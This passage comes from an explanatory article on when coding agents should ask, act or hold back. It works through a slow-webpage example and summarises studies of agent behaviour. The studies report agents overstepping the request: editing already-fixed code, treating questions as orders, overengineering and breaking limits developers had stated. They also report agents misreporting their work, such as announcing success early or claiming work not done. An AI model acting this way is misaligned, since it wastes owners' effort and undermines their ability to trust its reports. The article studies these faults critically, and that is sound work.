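To choose between the steps, the assistant also needs to know what success is worth. Suppose meeting the owner's standard is worth 10 points and missing it is worth nothing. The drawbacks, including the work of reading and maintaining the new code and the risk of faults, subtract 1 point for Step A, 4 for Steps A and B together, and 12 for all three.

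| Work done | Load time | Chance of meeting the standard | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 s | 0.75 | 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 |
| A and B | 1.4 s | 0.975 | 0.975 × 10 − 4 = 5.75 |
| A, B and C | 1.1 s | 1 | 1 × 10 − 12 = −2 |

Step A alone is the best of the three options. Adding step B makes the owner more likely to be satisfied, which adds 2.25 points, but doing the step subtracts 3. A alone and A with B were tied at 5 points each before the assistant read the remark, so the choice between them depends on one sentence from an old message.

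It does so only if the assistant has understood the sentence correctly, which depends on a judgment about what sort of owner would say it. Someone could argue that an owner who is losing visitors is more likely to want a very fast page. If the first two chances were swapped, to 0.3 and 0.5, the value of Step A alone would fall to 4.3 and the value of A and B together would be 5.7.

The scoring also gives no credit for a near miss, although an owner who wants the page to load as fast as possible would surely prefer 2.4 seconds to 8.0.

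### What a question is worth

The assistant could instead ask the owner what load time would be acceptable. Suppose first that asking costs nothing and the answer is always clear. If the owner wants under 3 seconds, the assistant does Step A, for a value of 9. If the owner wants under 1.5 seconds, it does A and B, for a value of 6. If the owner wants the page as fast as possible, all three steps would cost more than they are worth, so the assistant changes nothing and explains why, for a value of 0. The expected value is then:

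0.75 × 9 + 0.225 × 6 + 0.025 × 0 = 8.10

Without asking, the assistant can score at most 6.5, which is 1.6 points less than if it knew the standard. A question about the standard can therefore gain at most 1.6 points, and the assistant should go ahead without asking if writing the answer and waiting for it would lose more than that.

Before the remark about visitors, full knowledge would have raised the expected value from 5 to 7.2, so asking was worth at most 2.2. The old message then supplied part of the answer, which made asking less valuable.

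The assistant can gain most of this value by asking a simple question, such as "Would three seconds be fast enough?" If the owner says yes, Step A is worth 9. If the owner says no, there is a 90% chance that the standard is 1.5 seconds, so Steps A and B together are worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The expected value with the question is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.0, so asking adds 1.5 of the possible 1.6 points.

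Van Rooy shows that a question is worth nothing if no answer to it would change what the person does. For example, an assistant gains nothing by asking which browser a website's visitors use if it would do the same thing whatever the answer.

Dong and colleagues have language models apply the same rule. The model lists possible intentions with probabilities, imagines possible answers to a question, and calculates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if the gain exceeds the burden on the user. In one experiment, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing an illness was worth 10, with the same penalty per question, and the method kept asking for longer about the illness. Raising the stakes has the same effect in the slow page example. If meeting the owner's standard were worth 100 points instead of 10, A and B would be the best choice without asking,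 and a question would be worth up to 4.55 points.

The method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was very high: at the highest penalty in one comparison, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The rule depends on the model's probability estimates, so a model with poor estimates can apply the right formula and still ask too many questions.

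A rival approach values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this measure to teach models to ask more specific questions, because they otherwise tend to ask safe, generic ones. But an answer can reduce uncertainty about the goal without affecting the work. For example, the owner may want the page to be faster for customers or for the sales team, but knowing which doesn't help if both would accept three seconds. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, the uncertainty-based methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions with one of the models.

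### Doing Step A and offering Step B

The assistant can do Step A and offer the cache in Step B, so it doesn't have to choose between asking and guessing. Suppose a follow-up request loses the owner 1 point.

| Owner's standard | Probability | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 s | 0.75 | The owner accepts Step A | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Under 1.5 s | 0.225 | The owner asks for Step B | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |
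| As fast as possible | 0.025 | Step A isn't enough, and neither is B | −1 |

The expected value is 0.75 × 9 + 0.225 × 5 − 0.025 × 1 = 7.85. If an opening question also subtracts 1 point, asking first has an expected value of 8.10 − 1 = 7.10. Every owner has to answer an opening question, but only an owner who wants more has to respond to the offer. With these numbers, asking first is better only if the question subtracts less than a quarter of a point.

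Offering B also helps if the assistant has misread the remark about visitors. If the first two chances are swapped, doing A and offering B is still worth 6.9, compared with 6.4 for asking first and 5.7 for doing both without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer to ones where the user could correct it. Their assistant asked fewer questions when the user could make corrections, and its total of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for all the other methods. When the researchers gave models more time to reason, the models asked very few questions at the higher settings. The extra reasoning seemed to go into composing a better answer instead of considering whether the user had been clear.

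The offer only works if the owner knows what they have received. An owner who needs the page to load in 1.5 seconds can't tell from "The page is faster now" that there is more to ask for. The message should include the new load time, what Step B would add and what it might cost.

Taking the first step immediately is a bad idea if the owner can't reverse it. Suppose the page is slow because the database holds ten years of old orders, and the quickest fix is to delete them. If there is a 5% chance that someone needs those orders, and losing them would do 100 points of harm, deleting them does 5 points of harm on average. Interrupting the owner with a question does 1 point of harm, so asking first is better.

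Taking the first step before asking can also be a bad idea if the assistant would have to undo that step to reach the second. Suppose a load time under 1.5 seconds required a different database, and the assistant would have to remove the code from Step A before switching. If the removal subtracted more than about 3.3 points, asking first would be better. Similarly, cutting the colleague's memo to 250 words is a poor first step toward a full record of the delay, because the assistant would have to put back much of what it had cut.

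Asking first also makes more sense if the owner won't be available later. Li and colleagues made their agents ask all their questions before writing any code, because freelance projects can be long and clients may not be able to give feedback throughout. In the real conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first message came up in the first quarter of the conversation, which suggests that clients can supply many of the details early.

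### Whether agents ask

Coding agents often guess when they should ask, and tests may not catch this. In one small experiment, agents had to add an "expedite" priority to a program with two queues, one for returned goods and one for the warehouse. When the instructions made clear whether the change was for returns only or for both queues, all 12 runs put it in the right place. In nine other runs, the agents couldn't tell from the instructions or the code which was wanted, but they had a way to ask and a general instruction to use it. Five asked and stopped. The other four changed the code without asking, two for returns only and two for both queues, and all four passed every test.

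Nobody had decided which version was right, so the tests couldn't show it. Nine runs on a single task are too few to estimate how often agents guess.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale. Their 69 tasks came from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, where a mistake can delete data or take a service offline. They wrote each request in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran five combinations of model and agent software with all confirmation prompts switched off.

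When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Counting the runs in which they held back, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, and part of the difference came from the software around the model. One model asked in 31.8% of runs with its maker's software and in 10.5% with another program.

The agents were more likely to ask when the target was unclear, for example when a request mentioned "the old one" and there were several candidates. Vague wording about the action had a less consistent effect, and the agents asked less at the vaguest level than at the second vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, while a vague intention doesn't. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a live system (64.0% of runs) as when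 it would be contained (65.5%), although asking is most useful when a mistake would do more damage.

"Make it faster" specifies what to improve, so it is probably one of the requests that prompt fewer questions. However, the study didn't vary how good the result had to be, and it used small or inexpensive models that are weaker than today's best.

Models can perform much better when they ask for missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from 500 real reports of software problems and let agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Requiring the agents to ask questions raised their success rates by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened reports alone. The agents almost never asked questions when their instructions didn't mention asking.

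Telling agents that they could ask, or that asking was critical, helped some models far more than others. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly separated complete reports from incomplete ones 89% of the time, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 also asked better questions. It explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions per problem about what it couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, used roughly six and got only slightly more information. For the slow page, an agent should therefore measure what takes up the 8.0 seconds before it contacts the owner.

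More questions don't necessarily lead to better work. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while users could answer a smaller share of them. The researchers trained a small model to ask about information that affects the result and that a user is likely to have. An agent solved 22.4% of the problems with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports. It solved 36.8% when the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, and 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1.

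When the researchers removed the training requirement that the user be able to answer the questions, success dropped to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Good questions tended to be about things a user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. The page's owner can say whether three seconds is fast enough, but probably not which database results the agent should cache.

*CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, which resembles van Rooy's test. With a limit of five questions, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the three methods it was compared with, for all four agents tested.

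Models can also learn when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides gaps and contradictions that an agent discovers only as it works. It scores how many of these the agent asks about and how many of its questions are needed, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything or by staying silent. A model trained on this score got better at asking for help and completed more tasks, including in kinds of work it hadn't trained on.

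An agent can still get a task wrong after the owner answers its questions well. In Li and colleagues' tests of nine recent models, the best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after questioning the client. When the researchers checked the agents' understanding, the models gave wrong answers on between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. If the agent repeats the standard back, as in "I'll stop once the page loads in under three seconds", the owner has a chance to catch such a mistake before the work begins.

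Most of these experiments used a language model in place of the user. A simulated user replies at once and doesn't get tired of questions, so the results show much more about what agents gain by asking than about how much the questions burden users. For the slow page, that burden determines whether the assistant should ask first or do Step A and offer the rest.

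## Deciding whether to change anything and what may be touched

Sometimes the right response to a request for improvement is to change nothing. Suppose the owner of the slow page writes "make it faster" on Monday, a colleague repairs the repeated query on Tuesday, and a coding agent picks up the message on Wednesday. The page now loads in 2.4 seconds. The agent should measure the load time, tell the owner about the colleague's repair, and leave the code alone. If it assumes the page is still slow, it will look for something to change and will find something in most programs.

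### Bugs that someone has already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested whether agents notice when the work is already done. Their benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects. They gave the agent each bug report with code that already contained the developers' fix, instead of the faulty code it would normally get. The correct patch was therefore empty, although agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty.

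In the main version of the test, the agents could easily find out that the program had already been repaired, because it was ready to run and the repair was the latest entry in its change history. They still made needless changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The five models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, so the newest agents may do better or worse.

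Out-of-date reports are common in real projects. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an older finding that up to 49% of bug reports can be duplicates, so an agent working through a backlog unattended would run into many problems that somebody has already solved.

The same research group repeated the test on a second sample that included newer and less well-known programs, and added larger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. ETH Zurich reports in a blog post that no model left the code alone in much more than half of the cases, and that most did so in fewer than 30%. The models that were best at programming weren't the best at this, and the results were closer to those of a test of how readily models object to nonsensical requests. In one run, GLM-5 found the earlier change that had fixed the reported bug, then changed an unrelated part of the program to fix a fault that didn't exist.

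Gloaguen and colleagues call this action bias, the tendency to make a change even when none is needed.

### What the instructions change

The researchers also varied the instructions. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone, with a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
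| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug. If it is gone, report that and change nothing. Otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the models to reproduce a bug, meaning to make it happen again, made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini did worse with that request than with the bug report alone. An agent that can't trigger a bug has good evidence that it is gone, but both models improved only when the instruction listed leaving the code alone as an acceptable result.

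The records of Sonnet's runs suggest why. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the instruction also allowed it to change nothing, it recognised the fix in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%. Sonnet noticed the fix about equally often under both instructions, but was more likely to leave the code alone when told it could. A language model classified these records, and humans judged about a fifth of its flags to be wrong, so only the larger differences are informative.

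When given only the bug report, Sonnet more often looked for evidence first in the runs that ended correctly. It checked the history of changes in 63.8% of those runs, compared with 31.4% of the runs that ended in a needless edit. It also added a test more often in the correct runs, which is a harmless way to produce something. Of the runs with needless edits, 87.1% changed code unrelated to the reported bug, and 47.1% included an edit that didn't change the program's behavior.

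Letting the model think for longer hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest thinking setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents apply the wrong standard of success, and suspect that this comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a patch. They didn't test that explanation by training a model differently, so it remains a plausible guess.

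The page's owner could use the same remedy by writing, "If it already loads in under three seconds, tell me and leave it." This would spoil a test of the agent's own judgment, but that doesn't matter to an owner who just wants a working page. The instruction also didn't make the agents worse at ordinary bug fixing. Sonnet fixed 72.0% of genuine bugs without it and 72.5% with it.

### Repairs that are only half finished

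The instruction that worked best on fixed code made the agents perform worse when a repair was incomplete. In another version of the test, the researchers gave the agents 150 programs in which a weaker model had tried to fix the bug and failed. Given only the report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instruction allowed them to change nothing, those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

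The agents rarely fixed the bug even when they did change the code. Working from the report alone, Sonnet fixed 8.7% of these bugs and GPT-5.4 mini fixed 5.3%. The bugs were hard, since another model had already failed to fix them. But the agents fixed 27.3% and 24.4% of them when they started from the original code, so the failed repair seems to have misled them.

Action bias may not fully explain these results. Given only the report, Sonnet edited the code in 35.0% of the tasks that needed no repair and in 29.3% of those that did. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, but an agent that was merely too eager would have edited the broken code at least as often. Agents also have trouble telling correct code from incorrect code, and instructions about when to hold back can't fix that.

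Speed is easier to check than most bugs. Suppose the colleague's fix on Tuesday removed only half of the repeated queries. An agent that sees "fixed slow report page" in the change history might conclude that the work is done. If it measures the page, it will find a load time of 5.2 seconds and know that much of the problem remains.

A measurement alone can't always show whether a slow page still needs work, because slowness, unlike a bug, has no clear point at which it is fixed. If the page now loads in 2.4 seconds, the date of the owner's message matters. If the owner wrote on Monday, the complaint was about 8.0 seconds, and they may now be content. An owner who wrote on Thursday has seen the page at 2.4 seconds and wants it faster, so it would be wrong to change nothing.

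### Questions that are not requests

An agent can also make a needless change by treating a question such as "why is this slow?" as an order. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* measured how often agents do this. The researchers took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a language model take the user's place for up to three more exchanges. In the "only questions" condition, this simulated user asked how or why something worked and never requested a change.

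Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The researchers tested no Claude models. In one session, the user asked why a program continued silently after a failure instead of reporting it. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism, edited three files and added a change that nobody had mentioned. In another, the user asked how feasible an idea was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it had already implemented the idea.

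These counts include some harmless edits. A person checked ten of the automatic verdicts and agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents. After weighting the sample to match the full set, the researchers estimated that the person would have confirmed 55% of the flagged cases. Ten verdicts are too few for a precise figure, but agents probably changed how a program works in considerably fewer sessions than were counted.

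Some questions are requests. Someone who asks "Can you make this faster?" almost always wants the change made, and an owner who asks "why is this so slow?" may also be hoping for a repair. In one session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user's question "might be inviting a solution" and then edited the file. The guess wasn't absurd, but the agent could have explained the problem and offered to fix it.

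Anthropic advises developers to make clear when a model should change something and when it should only report or suggest. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model that when a person asks a question, describes a problem or thinks aloud, it should report its findings and wait for a request before fixing anything. Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, warns that a person who writes "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if they wanted the changes made. It advises writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. The guide also offers developers two ready-made instructions, one that makes the model carry out changes by default and one that makes it wait until someone clearly asks for them.

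For the slow page, a good answer to "why is this slow?" would name the repeated query and offer Step A. The owner then has the diagnosis and can approve the repair in one word.

### OpenAI's rules on scope

Once an agent knows that the owner wants a change, it has to decide what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has rules about this that neither users nor developers can override.

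Under the rule on the letter and spirit of instructions, the assistant should consider the intent and context behind a request as well as its wording, including unstated goals. But it may not act on goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never contact the colleague. For the slow page, the spirit of "make it faster" includes keeping the figures correct, though the owner didn't mention them, but not redesigning the report, even if readers would prefer the new design.

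A second rule covers tasks with several steps and effects in the real world. It requires a shared understanding of which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when the assistant must stop and check. OpenAI calls this the scope of autonomy. It covers more than which parts of a work may change, because it also includes, for example, spending and access to data.

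The product may determine much of this in advance. In one of the document's examples, a user who has turned on automatic code changes asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, and the assistant edits the function right away. In another, a user wants to book a business trip to London, and the assistant first lists its assumptions about flights, the hotel and a $4,000 budget so the user can confirm them.

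Once the user and the assistant have agreed on a scope, the assistant must keep to it, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would make the result much better, the assistant should say so and ask for approval. The scope also shouldn't be too narrow, because people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything without reading it.

A coding agent's settings clearly allow it to edit the page's code, but it's unclear whether they allow it to show readers slightly old figures, a side effect of the cache in Step B. Step A has no such effect, so under this rule the agent could do it at once but would need the owner's agreement before adding the cache.

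Under OpenAI's rule on side effects, the assistant should keep its actions in proportion to the goal and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. In one example, similar to a request to "tidy this up", a user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read and deleting old promotions. In the approved response, the assistant first shows the user a list of newsletters and offers to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. It checks even though the user has stated the scope quite precisely, because a mistake would be hard to undo.

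OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the points about side effects are considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, not a mechanical rule. An assistant that asked for approval before every edit would therefore misapply them. The article also describes the Model Spec as a target that the company's models don't yet fully meet, so only tests can show how the models behave.

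The rules on scope and side effects date from September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two revisions of the Model Spec after October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to either rule. The August revision clarified how assistants should handle false premises, which would include a report of a bug that no longer exists.

### Anthropic's advice on overengineering

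Anthropic's general guide is more specific about code. It says Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by adding extra files, needless layers of structure or flexibility that nobody requested. It includes an instruction developers can paste into their prompts, which tells the model not to add features, clean up the code around a bug fix, add comments to code it hasn't changed, guard against situations that can't arise, or design for possible future needs.

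An agent that followed this advice on the slow page would do Step A without renaming variables, adding explanatory comments to neighbouring functions or writing a general system for speeding up other reports. But the advice allows changes that are "clearly necessary". If Step A changes what a function returns, the agent has to update every other place that uses the function, even though the owner never mentioned them.

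Anthropic tells developers to treat advice that names a particular model as tested only on that model. Its guidance for newer models partly repeats the old advice. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, may still tidy or restructure code without being asked at higher effort settings, and Anthropic suggests a similar instruction to prevent this. The model also occasionally takes other unrequested actions, such as drafting an email or making a backup copy of the code. Claude Opus 5 often writes longer reports and summaries than earlier models, so Anthropic advises telling it to match their length to what the task needs.

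In other respects, the company has moved away from fixed rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The old instructions said to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some unusually complex code and for users who wanted comments. The new ones say to match the surrounding code, including in how many comments it has.

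This rule adapts better because the existing code is evidence of what its owner likes. But the rule covers only how new code should look, not how much to write. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut, which suggests the programs still work. An evaluation that only runs tests could still miss unneeded edits that break nothing.

Fable 5 can also do too little. It sometimes asks for permission when it already has enough information to proceed, or ends its turn by announcing work it hasn't done. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic recommends instructing the model to take reversible steps without asking when they follow from the request. Developers who paste in every warning against overengineering may therefore also need to remind the model to finish the task.

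### How often developers object

Published rules and artificial tests can't show how often agents overreach in daily use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and a second pass to discard poorly supported cases. They sorted the remaining 16,118 episodes into seven main categories, and an episode can belong to more than one.

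| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a limit or rule that the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a command or tool incorrectly | 2.9% |

The 10.2% is a share of the objections, not of the sessions. It amounts to about 1,640 episodes, an average of one for every 12 or 13 sessions, though a single session can contain several. Agents repeatedly took a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code, as in the "only questions" test, or treated a narrow task as a reason to add infrastructure or alter the program's design.

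The true number is probably higher, because developers who quietly undid an unwanted edit left no objection in the record. Some overreach also falls under the first category, because the developer had set an explicit limit. In one such case, an agent had to make a small change to let one database column hold empty values, and turned it into a full procedure for migrating the database.

Developers also complained often about agents that fell short. Misreporting, which includes announcing success too early, was more than twice as common as going beyond the request. Being told that a page is faster when it isn't is a worse problem for a developer than finding a few extra code comments.

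Among overreach episodes with a recorded ending, developers took over the work themselves in 13.3% of cases, the highest rate of any category. Tang and colleagues suggest that pressing undo is easier than explaining to the agent which edits to remove. Across all categories, 90.5% of episodes wasted effort or damaged trust without harming the system.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent per message. Overreach made up a shrinking share of them, while the share of broken limits and misreporting grew. The sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, and the study can't separate the effect of better models from changes in how people used them. Still, the decline is some evidence that unprompted overreach is becoming less of a problem than ignoring stated limits.

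### Fixing a nearby problem or reporting it

Keeping strictly to the request has drawbacks. Small faults accumulate in a program because none is worth a separate task, and the easiest time to fix one is when somebody has the file open and understands it. Programmers therefore often try to leave code a little better than they found it. An agent that has just read the slow page's code could correct a misleading name in seconds, while the owner would first have to notice it.

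But the agent saves time only on writing the edit. The owner still has to read it, and mixing it with other edits makes them all harder to check. Suppose the agent notices that the report's total leaves out refunds and adds them in the same patch as Step A. The owner sees a faster page with a different total and naturally suspects that the speed-up broke the figures. Undoing the patch would make the page slow again. The original total may also have been right, because the accounts department might count refunds elsewhere.

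The agent can instead finish Step A and add one sentence: "The total on this page leaves out refunds, and I haven't changed that." The owner then knows about the problem and can decide what to do. If leaving out refunds is a mistake, the agent can correct it in a separate patch that the owner can check, accept or undo. This also follows OpenAI's rule that an assistant should seek approval when a wider scope would substantially improve the result.

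The argument for wider edits is stronger when a small patch would hide a deeper fault. Suppose the agent skipped Step A and added only a cache. Most visits would be quick, but each time the stored copy expired, the next visitor would wait about 8 seconds while the page ran its repeated query again. The owner might test the page twice, find it fast, and then hear complaints for months.

The agent should fix the repeated query here, not just report it, because the query makes the page slow. The request covers any fault that causes the complaint, even in a file the owner didn't mention, but not faults that are merely nearby. An agent can usually tell the difference by asking whether the complaint would remain or come back if the fault weren't fixed.

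Sometimes the cause is too large to fix under a short request. If the query repeats because of a design that thirty other pages share, a full repair could take hundreds of lines of code and affect people who never complained. The agent should then make the local repair, explain the shared cause and let the owner decide whether to fix the rest.

The table applies this reasoning to things an agent might find while working on the slow page.

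| What the agent finds | Connection to the request | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The page repeats a database query | Causes most of the delay | Fix it |
| Another function relies on the code that Step A changes | Would break without an update | Update it |
| Two other reports repeat the query in the same way | Same fault on pages the owner didn't mention | Report it and offer the same repair |
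| The total leaves out refunds | Unrelated to speed, but possibly serious | Report it prominently |
| A variable has a misleading name | Unrelated to speed and minor | Leave it |

The last row is there because reports also take time to read. If the agent lists fifteen small imperfections, the owner may miss the one about refunds. An agent that works through bug reports overnight may also write its observations in a log that nobody opens, so whoever sets up the agent has to decide where those observations should go.

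An owner who can't read code needs to be told what the problem means for the business. They can decide what to do if they read that "customers who got their money back still count as sales", but "the sum omits rows with a negative amount" might mean nothing to them.

The same approach works for the memo. If it gives the delay as three weeks in the first paragraph and four in the last, the colleague who wrote "tidy this up" would surely want to know. The assistant can't tell which figure is right, and guessing to make them match would remove the only sign that one is wrong. It should leave both and point out the conflict. If it finds nothing else to fix, it can return the text unchanged and say so.

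## Telling needed edits from excess and missing ones

After an agent changes a program, somebody has to judge which of the changes the request needed. Suppose the owner of the slow page gets back a 60-line patch, and 12 of those lines stop the repeated query. The other 48 might be excess, or the page might break without them. The patch might also be missing a line it needed. Researchers measure excess mainly by comparing the patch with the smallest change known to work, or by removing pieces of the patch and checking whether anything stops working.

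### Comparing an edit with the smallest repair

Zhu and colleagues knew the smallest repair in advance because they broke working programs themselves. They took 400 short Python functions, about ten lines long on average, and planted one or two faults in each, such as a list position off by one or a "less than" sign changed to "less than or equal to". They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. The smallest repair reverses whatever was planted, and in half of the functions it changes a single token (one name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

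To measure an edit, the researchers counted the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version of the function into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance. They divided it by the number of tokens in the longer version, which gives a distance d between 0 and 1. With C for the broken function, G for the minimal repair and M for the model's repair:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

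Suppose the broken function has 50 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them, a distance of 1/50, or 0.02. A model makes the same replacement but also inserts a 30-token check for invalid input. Its version has 80 tokens and differs from the broken one by 31, a distance of 31/80, or 0.39. The excess is the difference between the two distances, 0.37. If the model had only replaced the token, the excess would be zero.

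One function had a single boundary off by one, and changing one line was enough to pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among those that passed the tests every time, the typical repair added from 2 to 60 lines depending on the model, so the excess came more from the model than from the task.

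Difficulty doesn't explain the excess either. Models repaired faults in the bounds of a slice, which picks out a stretch of a list, 87.4% of the time. Yet these repairs had an average excess of 0.353, the largest for any kind of fault the researchers singled out. The researchers suspect that models treat a tiny index mistake as a sign of deeper trouble, such as missing checks on the input.

The next table shows what the models added in 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair can appear in more than one row.

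| Kind of excess | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad checks, conversions or fallbacks | 64.2% | Handles text, lists and single values when only one check was wrong |
| A new way of computing the result | 63.2% | Replaces a short tally of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writes one large array to a file instead of one record per line |
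| New features | 23.6% | Adds a grid, a legend and extra lines to a chart |
| Backup data or resources | 3.2% | Adds a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

GPT-5.5 assigned these labels. When five models independently labelled a sample, they agreed well on four of the kinds but only moderately on different outputs or side effects (the third row). That row may contain the most harmful edits, since another program that reads the file one record at a time would stop working even though the function's own tests pass.

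People mostly agree with the measure. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with less excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, one person judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were sensible alternative repairs despite their high scores, and 4 were unclear.

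Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, also planted faults, but scored excess edits and unfinished work separately. Precision is the share of changed lines that the repair needed, and recall is the share of planted faults that the model fixed. A model that fixes two one-line faults by changing ten lines has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, at 76.1% and 75.7%, but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar mismatch between test results and precision on a harder set of faults.

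### Asking for a smaller edit

The easiest way to reduce excess edits is to ask the model to preserve the original code. Zhu and colleagues ran their whole test twice. The first request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the added instruction reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%.

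Excess fell in all 50 combinations, and correctness rose in 40. Excess fell most in the models that over-edited most. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting dropped from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, dropped from 0.070 to 0.056. The researchers suggest that a model told only to fix a function tries to produce robust code, and that the extra clause leads it to preserve the existing code.

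They also tried other wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction added to the request | Repairs that passed the tests | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Change no more than three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

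The three-line limit produced smaller edits than the other instructions, but slightly fewer correct repairs. It worked this well only because no planted fault needed a change to more than two lines. If an owner added the same limit to "make it faster", it would rule out Step A, which takes twelve lines. A fixed limit is useful to someone who already knows how large the right change is, but people who write "make it faster" seldom know this.

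Other researchers have found less benefit from such instructions. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared 28 systems that repair real programs. Systems told explicitly to keep changes small wrote patches that were on average 209% larger than the developers' patches, compared with 191% larger for systems without that instruction. The systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what the instruction does within any one of them. Zhu and colleagues changed only the one clause, so their result is better evidence that it helps. But two thirds of the excess remained in their test, and no model in the main test by Chai and colleagues exceeded 72% precision, even though all were told to edit minimally. The owner of the page should expect such a sentence to make the patch smaller, but not minimal.

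### Taking a patch apart

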